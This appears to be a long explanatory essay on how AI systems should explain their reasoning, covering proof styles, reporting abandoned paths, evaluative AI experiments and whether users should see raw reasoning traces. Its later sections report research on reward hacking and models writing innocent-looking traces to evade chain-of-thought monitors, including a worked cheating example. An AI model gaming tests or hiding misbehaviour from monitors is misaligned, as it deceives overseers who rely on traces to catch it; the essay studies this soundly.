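In Proposition 5.18, which is about ratios, Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems. The AI proof works directly from the definition of proportion, an approach Li and colleagues call "building from the ground up". The two proofs share no citations. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, its choices hardly changed.

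Some of the gap may arise because the researchers told the models to list everything they used, whereas Euclid's text often leaves axioms and definitions unstated. An AI judge, whose verdicts two of the researchers partly checked, found that about 68% of the Opus proofs followed Euclid's line of argument at a different level of detail, while only about 27% took a different route. But even when the researchers counted only citations of earlier propositions, the models still reached further back than Euclid did.

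Li and colleagues suggest that this style could help explain why mathematicians find AI proofs hard to follow, since a reader has to keep track of more distant and more interconnected results, but they didn't test this on readers. Their comparison also rests on one human author, working in a subject where the models had only a few hundred results to choose from. Still, the comparison suggests that readers can't rely on an AI system to take the steps they would find natural, which strengthens the case for explaining the steps it does take.

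In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue, more radically, that a proof is valuable mainly because of the work of producing it, during which mathematicians sharpen definitions, invent techniques and come to understand the structures they study. Even a failed proof can have this value. Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895 was full of errors, but it launched algebraic topology, and one of his false claims led him to the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied mathematicians for about a century.

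They conclude that text from an AI system contributes to mathematics only through what people do when they engage with it. They allow that a system could help as a good teacher does, by writing textbooks or answering questions about its theorems. On their view, a bare certificate is worth little, and a list of the system's reasons is valuable only if it starts the reader thinking.

Weatherall and Wolfson argue mostly from history and from what prominent mathematicians say about their work. This is reasonable evidence of what mathematicians value, but it has little bearing on a user who needs the factors of a number and doesn't want to take part in mathematics.

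### Reasons supplied afterwards

The main objection to this view is that a reason for a step can be good even if the system never had it. The motivated proof about n⁴ + 4 teaches the method well, though it doesn't describe how anyone first found the factors. Teachers often give reasons of this kind, and Wick and Thompson's reconstructive explanations likewise didn't have to match the system's actual reasoning.

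Clancey writes that medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis. He says biologists have discredited this explanation, but it still works as a reminder. He also found that doctors often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had consciously taken.

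For a learner, this objection largely succeeds, because she can check a reason for trying squares like any other claim about factoring. People who think a justification is enough can accept this too, since they treat how the system found its answer as a separate question. The two sides would still disagree about whether the system should explain its method when nobody has asked.

But an invented reason still has to be a good one, and someone who already knows the answer can easily choose a bad one. A system might explain that it looked for squares because 83 and 97 are close together. That is true and explains why the search was short, but it is useless as advice because nobody knows how close the factors are before finding them. A learner needs a reason that was available beforehand, such as that the first square above 8051 is quick to find and the difference is quick to check. The bacteria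 story has a related weakness. It helps a student remember one fact, but she could go wrong if she used it to work out another.

The objection is also much weaker when the reader wants to know about the system. When NEOMYCIN explained that it asks general questions before specific ones, a doctor could expect it to do so with her next patient, because the same metarules would choose the questions. She could not rely on an invented reason in this way. GPT-6 Astra could explain that it went back to the definition of proportion for Proposition 5.18 because that was the most direct route. This might be a fair point about the proposition, but a reader would not learn from it that the model relies heavily on definitions throughout the *Elements*, even when told to prefer established results.

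People who maintain a system can also use the real reasons. By 1993, Clancey no longer thought that a rule's justification was an objective record of why the rule was correct, because people can construct any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances change. He preferred to call it a design rationale, written after the fact to help later readers interpret and improve the rule. He thought a good rationale should describe how the previous version fell short in use, which nobody can work out from the finished rule alone.

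## The view that abandoned paths should be reported

A reader can understand why every step of a solution was worth taking and still not know what else the system tried. If she wants to extend the work, she may spend a week on an idea the system already abandoned. On this view, a report should include at least some of those failures.

Reporting an abandoned path can save the reader from trying it herself. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) describes AI agents that look for open problems in papers on functional analysis, a branch of mathematics, and try to solve them. The agents share a register of earlier attempts, which each agent checks before choosing a problem and updates afterwards. If an attempt fails but turns up something useful, the agent can leave a note. A run on a queue of 1,433 papers left 925 attempt records, although some cover searches or partial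 investigations rather than failures.

A report can also show how close a decision was. Suppose a system puts a house in the medium price band after nearly choosing the low one. A buyer who knows this might get a second valuation before making an offer.

Reporting abandoned paths can also teach someone to tell a good approach from a bad one. Take 8057, which is 7 × 1151. A system might subtract 8057 from each of ten squares above it, hoping to get another square, then give up and find the 7 by trial division. If the report mentions the squares, a student learns that it's worth trying a few, because each takes seconds, and that she should switch methods when they don't work. Otherwise she might keep trying squares on a similar number, when 8057 would have taken 490 of them.

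The details to report about an abandoned path depend on how the report will be used. To save someone from repeating the work, it has to give the reason the path was abandoned, since the system may have dropped a good approach only because it ran out of time. To show that a decision was close, it has to include the evidence for the runner-up. Someone learning from the report needs to know what made the system stop pursuing the path.

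### What published proofs leave out

Mathematicians rarely publish their dead ends. Gowers (2026) suggests in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that this could make it harder for language models to learn which approaches are worth pursuing.

Gowers tentatively attributes such successes to models' speed and wide knowledge of mathematics, which let them try many fairly standard ideas until one works. People don't have time to do that, so they rely on what he calls a "nose" for whether an approach is getting anywhere, and use it to cut most of the search short. He doesn't think models have quite acquired one yet. When he discusses open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often proposes approaches that seem promising until he thinks about them carefully. It also tends to report that it has reduced his question to a narrower one, and these reports become less encouraging with repetition.

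He gives two reasons why a nose might not develop by itself. Models learn from "tidied up proofs that hide the thought processes of their discoverers", so they rarely see which directions someone abandoned and why. And a system that can run a huge search has little incentive to learn to prune it. He acknowledges that human mathematicians also lack these records, but says they learn much of their judgement by doing research rather than imitating it.

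Gowers proposes that training still reward a model for solving a problem, but penalize it for exploring too many dead ends or for taking the answer from the literature. He thinks this might lead the model to search in a more human way and do better on problems where models have yet to make much impact. He presents this as an experiment worth trying.

He thinks language models will probably develop a nose, and quite soon. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticises another outlet for presenting him as a sceptic despite this.

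He also doesn't argue that a system should describe its dead ends to users. But students read the same tidied-up proofs, so the gap he describes affects them as well. His penalty might help a little, since a system that avoided hopeless approaches would have fewer failures to report, and a larger share of those would have looked promising. It could also backfire if the developer counted dead ends by reading the model's trace, because the model could reduce its penalty by leaving them out.

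### Evidence for and against several answers

An AI system can also keep options visible by letting the user decide which to reject. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster, though the names may have influenced their choice.

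Miller calls the Prudence design "evaluative AI". The system can narrow the options to a manageable number, but it doesn't have to recommend one. For a patient who might have either of two diseases, it would show the evidence for and against each. A contrastive explanation justifies the system's choice over an alternative without giving reasons the alternative might be right. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore.

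The evidence can cover a disease the system never seriously considered, so it doesn't have to describe how the system worked. People who think a justification is enough can therefore accept this design too.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled comparison of this design with more familiar ones, which they believed was the first. They asked 302 people without specialist knowledge to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. For every feature of a house, such as its age, the program calculated how much more common that feature was at one price level than at the others. If old houses were three times as common among low-priced houses as among the rest, age would count in favour of "low", with a weight of log 3.

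One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence bearing on it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. The evaluative group saw evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction. The researchers chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. They scored people's stated probabilities with the Brier score, an average squared error on which lower is better.

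| What people saw | Brier score | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.290 | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 0.295 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 0.267 | 53% | 24% |

The evaluative group, which saw all the evidence, did best overall and took no longer than the others. But its advantage over the group that saw predictions depends on how often the model is wrong. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, the evaluative group would wrongly agree or disagree with the model less often only when the model was right less than about 76% of the time. With a model that was right 90% of the time, the evaluative group would make these mistakes in 27% of cases, against 23% for the group that saw predictions. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably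 rely on a better model differently.

In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices. Those in the evaluative group used the evidence more, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. For one house, though, the evidence clearly favoured the wrong price and everyone in the group followed it, so showing several options doesn't help much if the evidence about them is bad.

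Kornowicz (2024) got a less favourable result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. Accurate estimates could earn them a bonus of up to £6. Some participants had no help, while others saw a recommendation, the evidence for and against, or both. Those in the evaluative group had to click to see either side of the evidence. Kornowicz found no significant improvement in their decisions and little engagement with the evidence. Four cases gave them little practice, although Miller intends the design for infrequent decisions. The result suggests that people may not look for alternatives even when they are one click away.

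*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) describes the experiment closest to an ordinary report of abandoned paths. In it, 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in each of several sets of 16 words. The AI assistance, which GPT-4 had generated in advance, was right 70% of the time. Some participants explored the evidence without a recommendation, and others received a recommendation alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring alternative interpretations. A control group had no assistance.

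Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who had only a recommendation. All three groups with recommendations needed less evidence than the control group before they said that a theme was present, while people who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as the control group.

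Benk and Miller regard the lower threshold as a hidden bias. In a criminal investigation, it could lead to more false accusations. But their unaided participants were already very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so whether a lower threshold is worse depends on which does more harm, missing a theme or reporting one that isn't there.

Once people had a recommendation, their threshold fell by about as much with the tool for exploring alternatives as without it, which is a more awkward result for this view. Any benefit of evaluative AI may therefore come largely from withholding the answer. But a report of abandoned paths usually comes with an answer, and withholding it isn't much use to someone who asked for one.

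### A fault with two possible causes

When a data centre breaks down, engineers need a diagnosis, but the evidence may not settle the cause. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for these cases. It starts with several possible causes and breaks each into checkable claims. Specialised agents look for evidence and mark each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided. The system ranks the causes by supported claims minus contradicted ones. It can then declare the case resolved or stop without a firm conclusion.

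Either way, the system reports its leading hypothesis, any alternatives that remain plausible, any conflicting evidence, the evidence that would distinguish between the causes, and a recommended next check. It builds this record during the investigation so that it doesn't have to reconstruct the alternatives later.

In one incident, the servers had a surge of connections, a heavy load and signs of storage trouble. A version of JustDiag without this record-keeping confidently identified the disks as the cause. The full version identified the surge overwhelming the application as the more likely cause, but kept storage as a possible cause and listed the checks needed to rule it out.

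A simplified version of this fault shows what an engineer gains. Suppose a website slows down, with far more open connections than usual and long waits for the disk. A flood of visitors could cause both, because each visitor's request uses the disk, but so could a failing disk, because slow requests keep connections open longer. The engineer should limit new connections in the first case and move the data to another disk in the second.

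Suppose the system rates a flood of connections as twice as likely as a disk fault, and trying the wrong remedy wastes an hour. If its report mentions only the flood, the engineer limits connections and is wrong one time in three, so she loses 20 minutes on average. A fuller report adds that a failing disk is still plausible, and that the order of events would help distinguish the two, since in a flood the number of connections should rise before the disk slows down. If she can check this in 5 minutes and the check identifies the true cause nine times in ten, she loses 5 minutes on the check and an average of 6 on wrong remedies, or 11 in total.

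Knowing the alternative is useful here because it was a close second. If the system were already 98% sure of the flood, acting on that belief immediately would waste little more than a minute on average, and the check wouldn't be worth making.

People who think a justification is enough would also report an alternative that is still open, just as they would report the findings against other diagnoses in medicine. The disagreement is sharper over alternatives that have been ruled out. If the check shows that the disk is not at fault, the system can justify its diagnosis without mentioning the disk, but a note on why it rejected that hypothesis could stop the next engineer from replacing the disk anyway.

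Bi and colleagues tested JustDiag on 66 real incidents. Another AI model gave its diagnoses an average score of 57.7, against 51.0 for the version without the record. JustDiag also took about 45% longer and completed 62 cases rather than 65. In a smaller test on ten incidents, removing the competition between hypotheses slightly raised the diagnosis score, from 53.6 to 55.8. That test is too small to settle much, but it doesn't support the idea that making hypotheses compete improves the answer itself. The researchers didn't test whether engineers made better decisions with the record.

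### Learning from wrong solutions

*Finding and fixing errors in worked examples* (Große and Renkl, 2007) gives more direct evidence about learners. Students studied solutions to probability problems, with some seeing only correct solutions and others seeing wrong ones as well. Students who already knew the subject fairly well benefited from the wrong solutions when they later solved unfamiliar kinds of problem. Students who knew little did not, although marking the errors helped them. This makes sense, because a beginner who can't find a mistake may learn it as correct.

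Beginners can sometimes benefit from seeing wrong answers. In *The effectiveness of using incorrect examples to support learning about decimal magnitude* (Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, 2012), some schoolchildren compared a wrong example with a correct one, while others compared two correct examples. The first group learned more, whatever they knew beforehand. Most of the wrong examples reflected common misconceptions about decimals, so many of the children may have been about to make the same mistakes.

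A later review by Barbieri and colleagues, *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (2023), combined 55 studies and found larger benefits in those that used only correct examples than in those that included wrong ones. The studies differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that adding a wrong example does harm, but it's a good reason not to add them routinely.

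An AI system's abandoned path also differs from most of these examples because it may contain no mistake. Trying squares on 8057 is valid but slow. The student has to learn when to stop, which is harder to mark on the page than an error. The research still suggests that a report for a beginner should at least explain where and why a failed approach went wrong.

### Choosing which dead ends to report

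Most dead ends are of no use to anyone. They include mistyped commands, searches that returned nothing and slight variations on ideas that had already failed. Even at ten seconds each, reading all 925 of the mathematical attempt records would take more than two and a half hours. Defenders of this view therefore need a rule for leaving things out. A reasonable one is to report an abandoned path if it meets any of these conditions:

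- The reader would probably try it. How much this matters depends on what trying it would cost her. If a path takes two hours to explore and a sentence about it takes ten seconds to read, the sentence saves time overall as long as it stops more than one reader in 720 from trying it. For expensive paths, then, "probably" is too strict.
- It failed for an instructive reason, meaning one that applies to other problems. "The method is slow when the factors are far apart" qualifies, but "the connection dropped" doesn't. If forty attempts failed for the same reason, one sentence can cover them all.
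- It nearly won, so that a small change in the evidence or in the reader's priorities could reverse the choice. The report should then say what that change would be, as with the order of events in the website fault.

The system has to guess what its reader would try, and it will sometimes guess wrong. If it has kept a record of the paths it left out, it can make up for this by answering questions about them. The rule also selects failures by how useful they are to the reader, so it doesn't cover those that matter because they change how confident she should be in the result.

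The only abandoned path in factoring 8051 was trial division. A learner would very probably try it, so the rule includes it. One sentence is enough to explain that trial division could have taken up to 24 divisions, whereas checking the first square took only a subtraction. Trial division didn't come close to changing the answer, because both methods give the same factors. The rule leaves out repeated checks of the arithmetic. A reader who only wants the factors doesn't need the sentence about trial division either.

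## Whether users should see the whole trace

Even with a rule for choosing which dead ends to report, the system or its developer still decides what the reader finds out. People who want the whole trace shown object to this because they think readers should be able to see everything the model wrote while working, however untidy, and pick out what matters to them.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant for the cheapest way to get to Leeds by nine on Friday, and it recommends a £14 coach. Early in its trace, the model wrote that she probably wanted a single ticket, and it then compared only single fares. But she is coming back the same evening, and a £22 return train ticket would cost less than two coach tickets. The justification, a list of single fares, is accurate. If she could see the trace, she could find the mistaken assumption and tell the assistant she needs a return. A summary such as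 "compared fares from four operators" would not show her that assumption.

Some users say they relied on traces in this way. In *Massive Regression*, a 2025 thread on Google's developer forum, people complained that Google had replaced the raw traces of its Gemini models with summaries. One user wrote that the raw text had let him correct the model's misreadings, and that it mentioned flaws in his material that the final answer left out. People who post complaints aren't a representative sample, but the use they describe is sensible.

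The assistant should have stated its assumption in the answer, as someone who prefers shorter reports could reply, but a model can only flag an assumption it recognises as one. The assistant got the ticket wrong because a single seemed the obvious reading.

Outside researchers also complain that hidden traces limit what they can study. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers scored only the models' final assessments, because OpenAI never releases the raw trace of these models and the summary it supplies is often empty. They could judge whether a legal argument was good, but had no reliable text showing how the model had arrived at it. Without the trace, researchers have little but the answers to study, because they can't inspect the internal workings of closed models either, as *Making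 AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), an essay from the Social Science Research Council, points out.

Another argument for showing users the whole trace is that they pay for it. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, objected as a programmer that OpenAI charged him for reasoning it wouldn't let him read, and called this a big step backwards. Amazon's cloud business AWS, which resells Anthropic's Claude models, warns customers in *Extended thinking* that they pay for the full trace and not the summary, so the billed token count won't match the text they receive. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of working and a 500-token answer, nearly 98% of the charge for its output is for text the customer can't see. She can't tell whether the model used those tokens for useful work or for repeating itself. The complaint about pricing is fair, but it is a weaker reason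 for disclosure, since a flat price per answer would resolve it without showing her the trace.

### From open traces back to summaries

OpenAI hid the trace when it announced o1, an early reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and explained why in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The company hoped to monitor traces for problems such as signs that a model was manipulating the user. It said this required letting the model write freely, so OpenAI could not train the trace to follow its policies or please users. But it also didn't want to show users a trace that hadn't been trained to be acceptable. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it trained the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer and showed users a model-written summary of the trace.

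OpenAI also discouraged users from asking about the reasoning trace. Business Insider reported that month that some users had received warnings after using the phrase "reasoning trace", including one who had told the model not to tell him anything about it.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that showed users its full trace. According to the Social Science Research Council's essay, this became hugely popular and put pressure on Western companies to follow. On 6 February, OpenAI began showing more of its o3-mini model's reasoning, as *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025) reported. On 24 February, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its raw trace visible.

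Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gave reasons for and against showing users the whole trace. Seeing it would help users understand and check answers, and perhaps get better ones. Anthropic's researchers had also used contradictions between a model's trace and its answer to look for deception, and people found the traces interesting. But the trace sounded colder than Claude's usual replies and contained wrong and half-formed ideas, because Anthropic hadn't trained it to have Claude's character. It also might not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning, and it could help people get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic called the feature a research preview and said it would reconsider whether to show the trace in later models.

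With the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, Anthropic began using a smaller model to summarise longer traces. Only around 5% of traces were long enough to need a summary, according to Anthropic's report on those models, which a commenter quotes in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*. Anthropic now tells developers in its guide that they never receive the raw trace. They can ask for a summary or for no text, and the company's *Building with extended thinking* lists no text as the default for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026.

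OpenAI's policy depends on who runs the model. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks anyone who hosts GPT-OSS, the company's downloadable model, to return the raw trace to developers unless they decline it. It says the models OpenAI hosts won't offer this for now.

*Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed what companies disclosed in March 2025. The entries for DeepSeek and xAI below come from that survey, and both companies may have changed their practice since.

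| Company | What it shows | As of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A summary, sometimes empty for developers; the raw trace only for downloadable models | August 2026 |
| Anthropic | A summary or nothing; developers also get an encrypted copy of the trace, which they can pass back but not read | 2026 |
| Google | A summary | 2026 |
| DeepSeek | A detailed and apparently raw trace, to users and developers | March 2025 |
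| xAI | Formatted reasoning text for Grok 3, even to free users | March 2025 |

Competition from DeepSeek therefore opened up some traces for a few months, but didn't keep them open at Anthropic or Google.

### Traces written for an audience

OpenAI's argument about monitoring has more to it than a wish for privacy. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The argument then runs as follows:

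1. If the grader sees only the answer, the model gains nothing directly by making its trace look good. The trace only has to help it reach a good answer.
2. If users can read the trace, some of them will complain when it is rude, strange or alarming.
3. The developer then has a motive to let the grader score the trace as well.
4. A model can improve that score by changing what it does, or by changing what it writes about what it does. The second is often easier.
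5. The trace ends up more pleasant and less informative, for users and for the developer.

A small example shows why the fourth step is plausible. Suppose a model scores 1 point when its program passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, for an average of 0.6 points. The model can also cheat by writing a program that recognises the tests and always passes, which scores 1 point whether or not the trace mentions the trick. The developer then tries to stop the cheating by subtracting 1 point whenever the trace mentions it. Cheating openly now scores 0, while honest work still averages 0.6 and cheating silently still scores 1, so the model scores highest by cheating without mentioning it.

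*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarises work by Baker and colleagues, who found that models penalised for bad reasoning in their traces still cheated but wrote innocent-looking traces. When McCarthy and colleagues penalised particular strings of text, the models began to write the same reasoning in code.

Step 3 is a choice, because a company can show users a trace without training on their reactions to it. OpenAI's stated reason for hiding the trace therefore holds only if the company couldn't resist training on those reactions, or would find the unpolished text too embarrassing to show. That worry is reasonable, since a company that displays thousands of pages of odd text every minute will hear about the worst of them. The pressure can also be indirect. If users rate whole conversations and the company trains on those ratings, people who dislike a trace may mark down a good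 answer.

Anthropic also suggested in 2025 that a model might learn during training that its trace will be displayed, and start to hide things without anyone penalising it, though it called this possibility much more speculative. There is now some evidence for a related effect. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports that Haskins and colleagues trained models only on documents that described a monitor, and the models learned to leave their misbehaviour out of the trace. But this evidence concerns monitors, and hiding the trace from users doesn't remove the monitor. OpenAI announced in 2024 that it hoped to read its models' traces, and later models may well have learned this from their training text.

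Hiding traces hasn't reliably stopped graders from reading them either. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had accidentally read the traces during the training of several recent models. It found this by building a system to detect such mistakes and running it on past training. OpenAI showed a draft of its report to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published its assessment as *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

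OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have done much harm, and gave three kinds of evidence:

- Graders that could see the trace gave much the same scores as graders that couldn't.
- A measure of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the trace stayed fairly constant over the affected training. For one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on the measure.
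- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on traces, and the properties it was tracking didn't change substantially. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had. His remaining doubt is about rare events. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Suppose a troubling goal appeared in one trace in a thousand, and the grader marked down only those traces. Out of a million attempts, the grader would score 15,000 traces, of which 15 would be troubling. (The review gives 150, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) Two graders that differed so rarely would look identical in OpenAI's comparison, since even rewording a grader's instructions probably changes its scores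 more. But the training run may have been large enough for even this small fraction to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the accident had led these models to suppress something of this kind.

He also said that readers who trust OpenAI will find the report very reasonable, but that it will not convince those who suspect the company of choosing its evidence to reassure people. This is because OpenAI withheld some of the information they would need, including the scale of the training, which is a commercial secret.

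Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to the review, traces were exposed to grading in 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised the company's procedures, though it noted that Anthropic didn't rely much on readable traces in its claims about risk.

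Keeping every grader away from the trace may not be enough to protect it. The same model writes the trace and the answer, so training it to write agreeable answers can make its traces more agreeable too. Redwood's reviewer thinks this spillover could plausibly matter more than the accidental grading. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists spillover among several threats and adds that a badly designed reward can have the same effect.

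The pressure argument is a good reason not to grade traces. It is a weaker reason to hide them, because developers could show traces without grading them, and because they have graded hidden traces by mistake. The argument works best as a defence of summaries. If a separate model writes the text that users see, the developer can train that model to be polite without grading the trace. Anthropic uses a separate model for its summaries, and the model that does the reasoning never sees them, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*.

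### Copying by rivals

A company can train a smaller model on text from a larger one, which is called distillation. Traces are especially useful for this because they can teach the smaller model a method, such as looking for a nearby square when factoring a number, while the answer 8051 = 83 × 97 teaches it only one fact.

A rival doesn't need many traces to train a capable model. Chen and colleagues describe a project that trained an existing model of moderate size on 1,000 questions with carefully chosen traces, and gave it extra time to work. The resulting model beat o1-preview, the first version of o1 that OpenAI released, by up to 27% on competition mathematics. A rival could collect 1,000 traces as an ordinary customer, so limiting how much each customer can see would offer little protection.

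Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage of open traces as well as a risk. Small models can run on a phone or a laptop, and their users depend less on a few large companies. The developer would see copying as a harm, though everybody else might see it as a benefit. The developer can fairly reply that it won't pay for expensive training if competitors can get the results by asking 1,000 questions, and that its users would then lose too.

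Hiding traces may give a company only limited protection from rivals. OpenAI hid o1's traces from the start, and DeepSeek released a rival reasoning model four months later. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Whether or not that is true, hiding the traces didn't stop DeepSeek from building a competitor. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that researchers have recovered hidden traces from several companies' models. Secrecy may still slow rivals down and raise their costs, which is often all a company expects of a trade secret.

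This argument is also separate from whether the trace would help the person reading a particular answer. A patient who wants to see how a system reached her diagnosis isn't training a model. The company's interest is a reason to attach conditions to her access, such as a ban on using the text for training, but it doesn't show that the trace is useless to her.

### Private and harmful material

A trace can contain material that the answer leaves out for good reason. When a model works out how to answer a question about a dangerous substance, its trace may include details that the answer omits. Anthropic said in 2025 that this happened rarely, on topics including child safety, cyber attacks and dangerous weapons. It also thought that people could study a trace to plan better ways around the model's safeguards.

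Privacy problems arise mainly when the trace reaches someone other than the person whose information is in it. If a user uploads her own medical records, she loses no privacy when the trace quotes them back to her. But suppose a shop's AI assistant can search all its customers' orders. While answering one customer, it might open another's record by mistake, copy an address into its trace, detect the error and leave the address out of the answer. Showing the trace would disclose the address. The same problem arises on a larger scale when researchers collect traces from many users, and Chen and colleagues would require them to remove anything that identifies a person.

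A developer can hide the dangerous part of a trace and show the rest, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When part of a trace was potentially harmful, the company encrypted it, and the user saw a message that the rest of the thought process wasn't available. The model could still use the encrypted text.

The removed passage may be the one that explains the answer. To catch an address in a shop's records, a filter must also identify whose address it is, which is harder than spotting a discussion of weapons. Still, a visible gap is more honest than a smooth summary, since the reader at least knows that something is missing. If harmful passages are as rare as Anthropic said, they justify removing those passages but not the other traces.

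### Long and confusing text

Traces are often hard to read. Ronacher thinks the traces of open models are long and confusing, and that this is probably a good reason to keep them apart from what users normally see. Chen and colleagues mention traces that paraphrase the question at length without making progress, and others that switch between languages. A trace of 20,000 tokens is roughly 15,000 words, which takes an hour to read at 250 words a minute.

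A user who reads the whole trace may draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports that, even in school mathematics, correct answers often come with invalid traces, and more often on harder problems. A user who finds a bad step might therefore reject a correct answer, while one without the expertise to find it might trust the answer more because so much work seems to have gone into it.

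But a company can deal with length by collapsing the trace by default, so that nobody has to open it. On Google's forum, users in *Massive Regression* asked for a switch between the summary and the raw text. A person who wants to know only whether the assistant assumed a single ticket can search the text for "single", or ask another model to look for unstated assumptions. Of the four arguments for withholding traces, the one about length is the easiest to answer. It supports showing a summary first, but gives little reason to withhold the full trace from readers who want it.

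### What trace summaries leave out

If most users are going to see summaries, the quality of those summaries matters. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a separate model write them. AWS says that the first few lines of a Claude summary are more detailed than the rest, to help programmers improve their prompts. A change of plan late in the trace may therefore get less space than the model's early reasoning.

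Summaries are also sometimes missing. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a programmer who had asked for detailed summaries reported a reply in August 2025 that contained 12 empty ones. When OpenAI expanded what o3-mini showed, the news report on the change described the earlier summaries as "at times erroneous" but gave no frequency.

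A summary can omit part of the trace or misstate it. For 8051, "found the factors using a nearby square" is accurate but leaves out the abandoned trial division, while "divided by small primes until it reached 83" is false. A test would need to measure both failures. Someone could take a few hundred traces, list the assumptions, abandoned paths and mistakes in each, and count how many appear in the summary. They could then count the statements in the summary that nothing in the trace supports.

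Only a company with both texts can easily check a summary against the full trace. According to the Social Science Research Council's June 2025 essay, no tools existed for measuring how faithful summaries were. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* has since made the closest thing to a test, a comparison that found the hidden text of Claude models was about five times as long as the summary. That difference is weak evidence about accuracy, because a summary is supposed to be shorter, and a trace with many repeated checks could lose four-fifths of its words without losing anything a reader wants. The researchers also inspected a few pairs by hand. In 9 of 18 traces from Opus models on competition mathematics, the hidden text stated the answer before deriving it. A reader would want to know that, since it suggests that the model may not have first reached the answer through the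 derivation. But 18 traces are too few to show how often summaries mislead people, and no company appears to have published an error rate.

Anything the summary leaves out adds to what the trace already omits, and Anthropic's own tests suggest that traces very often omit factors that influenced the model. If, for illustration, a trace included the deciding factor 70% of the time and the summary kept it in 80% of those cases, the reader would learn of it only 56% of the time. Showing her the whole trace would raise this to 70% at most.

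### Different access for different people

Several proposals try to keep the benefits of open traces without showing them to everyone. Chen and colleagues suggest three tiers:

- Academic users would see raw traces, along with figures for the model's confidence. They would have to pass an ethics review for sensitive subjects, remove personal information, and agree not to redistribute the text or use it commercially.
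- Businesses would buy licences for restricted access, at prices that rise with the risk and the amount of use. Digital watermarks would help trace leaks, and violations could cost up to twice the licence fee.
- General users would get a short account in numbered steps, with a warning that it may be wrong, and could switch between a simple and a more detailed version.

The tiers address the worry about copying fairly well, since a contract can forbid copying and a watermark can help prove that it happened. They do less for the ordinary user. Chen and colleagues want her version to be complete, but also to avoid "speculative detours" and to lead logically to the conclusion. A detour is often an abandoned path, and a real search seldom leads logically to its conclusion. Software that tidied the trace to meet this standard could easily produce a plausible but unfaithful account. In the Leeds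 example, it might remove the sentence the traveller needed.

The Social Science Research Council's essay divides access by what people need the trace for. Businesses that use AI in critical applications would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators of high-risk systems would get auditable decision records. Some such access existed informally in 2025, when Anthropic's documentation for the Claude 4 models directed customers who needed full traces in rare cases to its sales team, leaving the company to decide whose need was good enough.

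In 2025, Anthropic suggested a different compromise: keep the trace private by default, but train the model to answer truthfully when someone asks about it. The traveller could then ask whether the assistant had considered return tickets. The idea is attractive for someone who knows what to ask, but the traveller couldn't check the reply, and a model that no longer had access to its earlier trace might have to guess.

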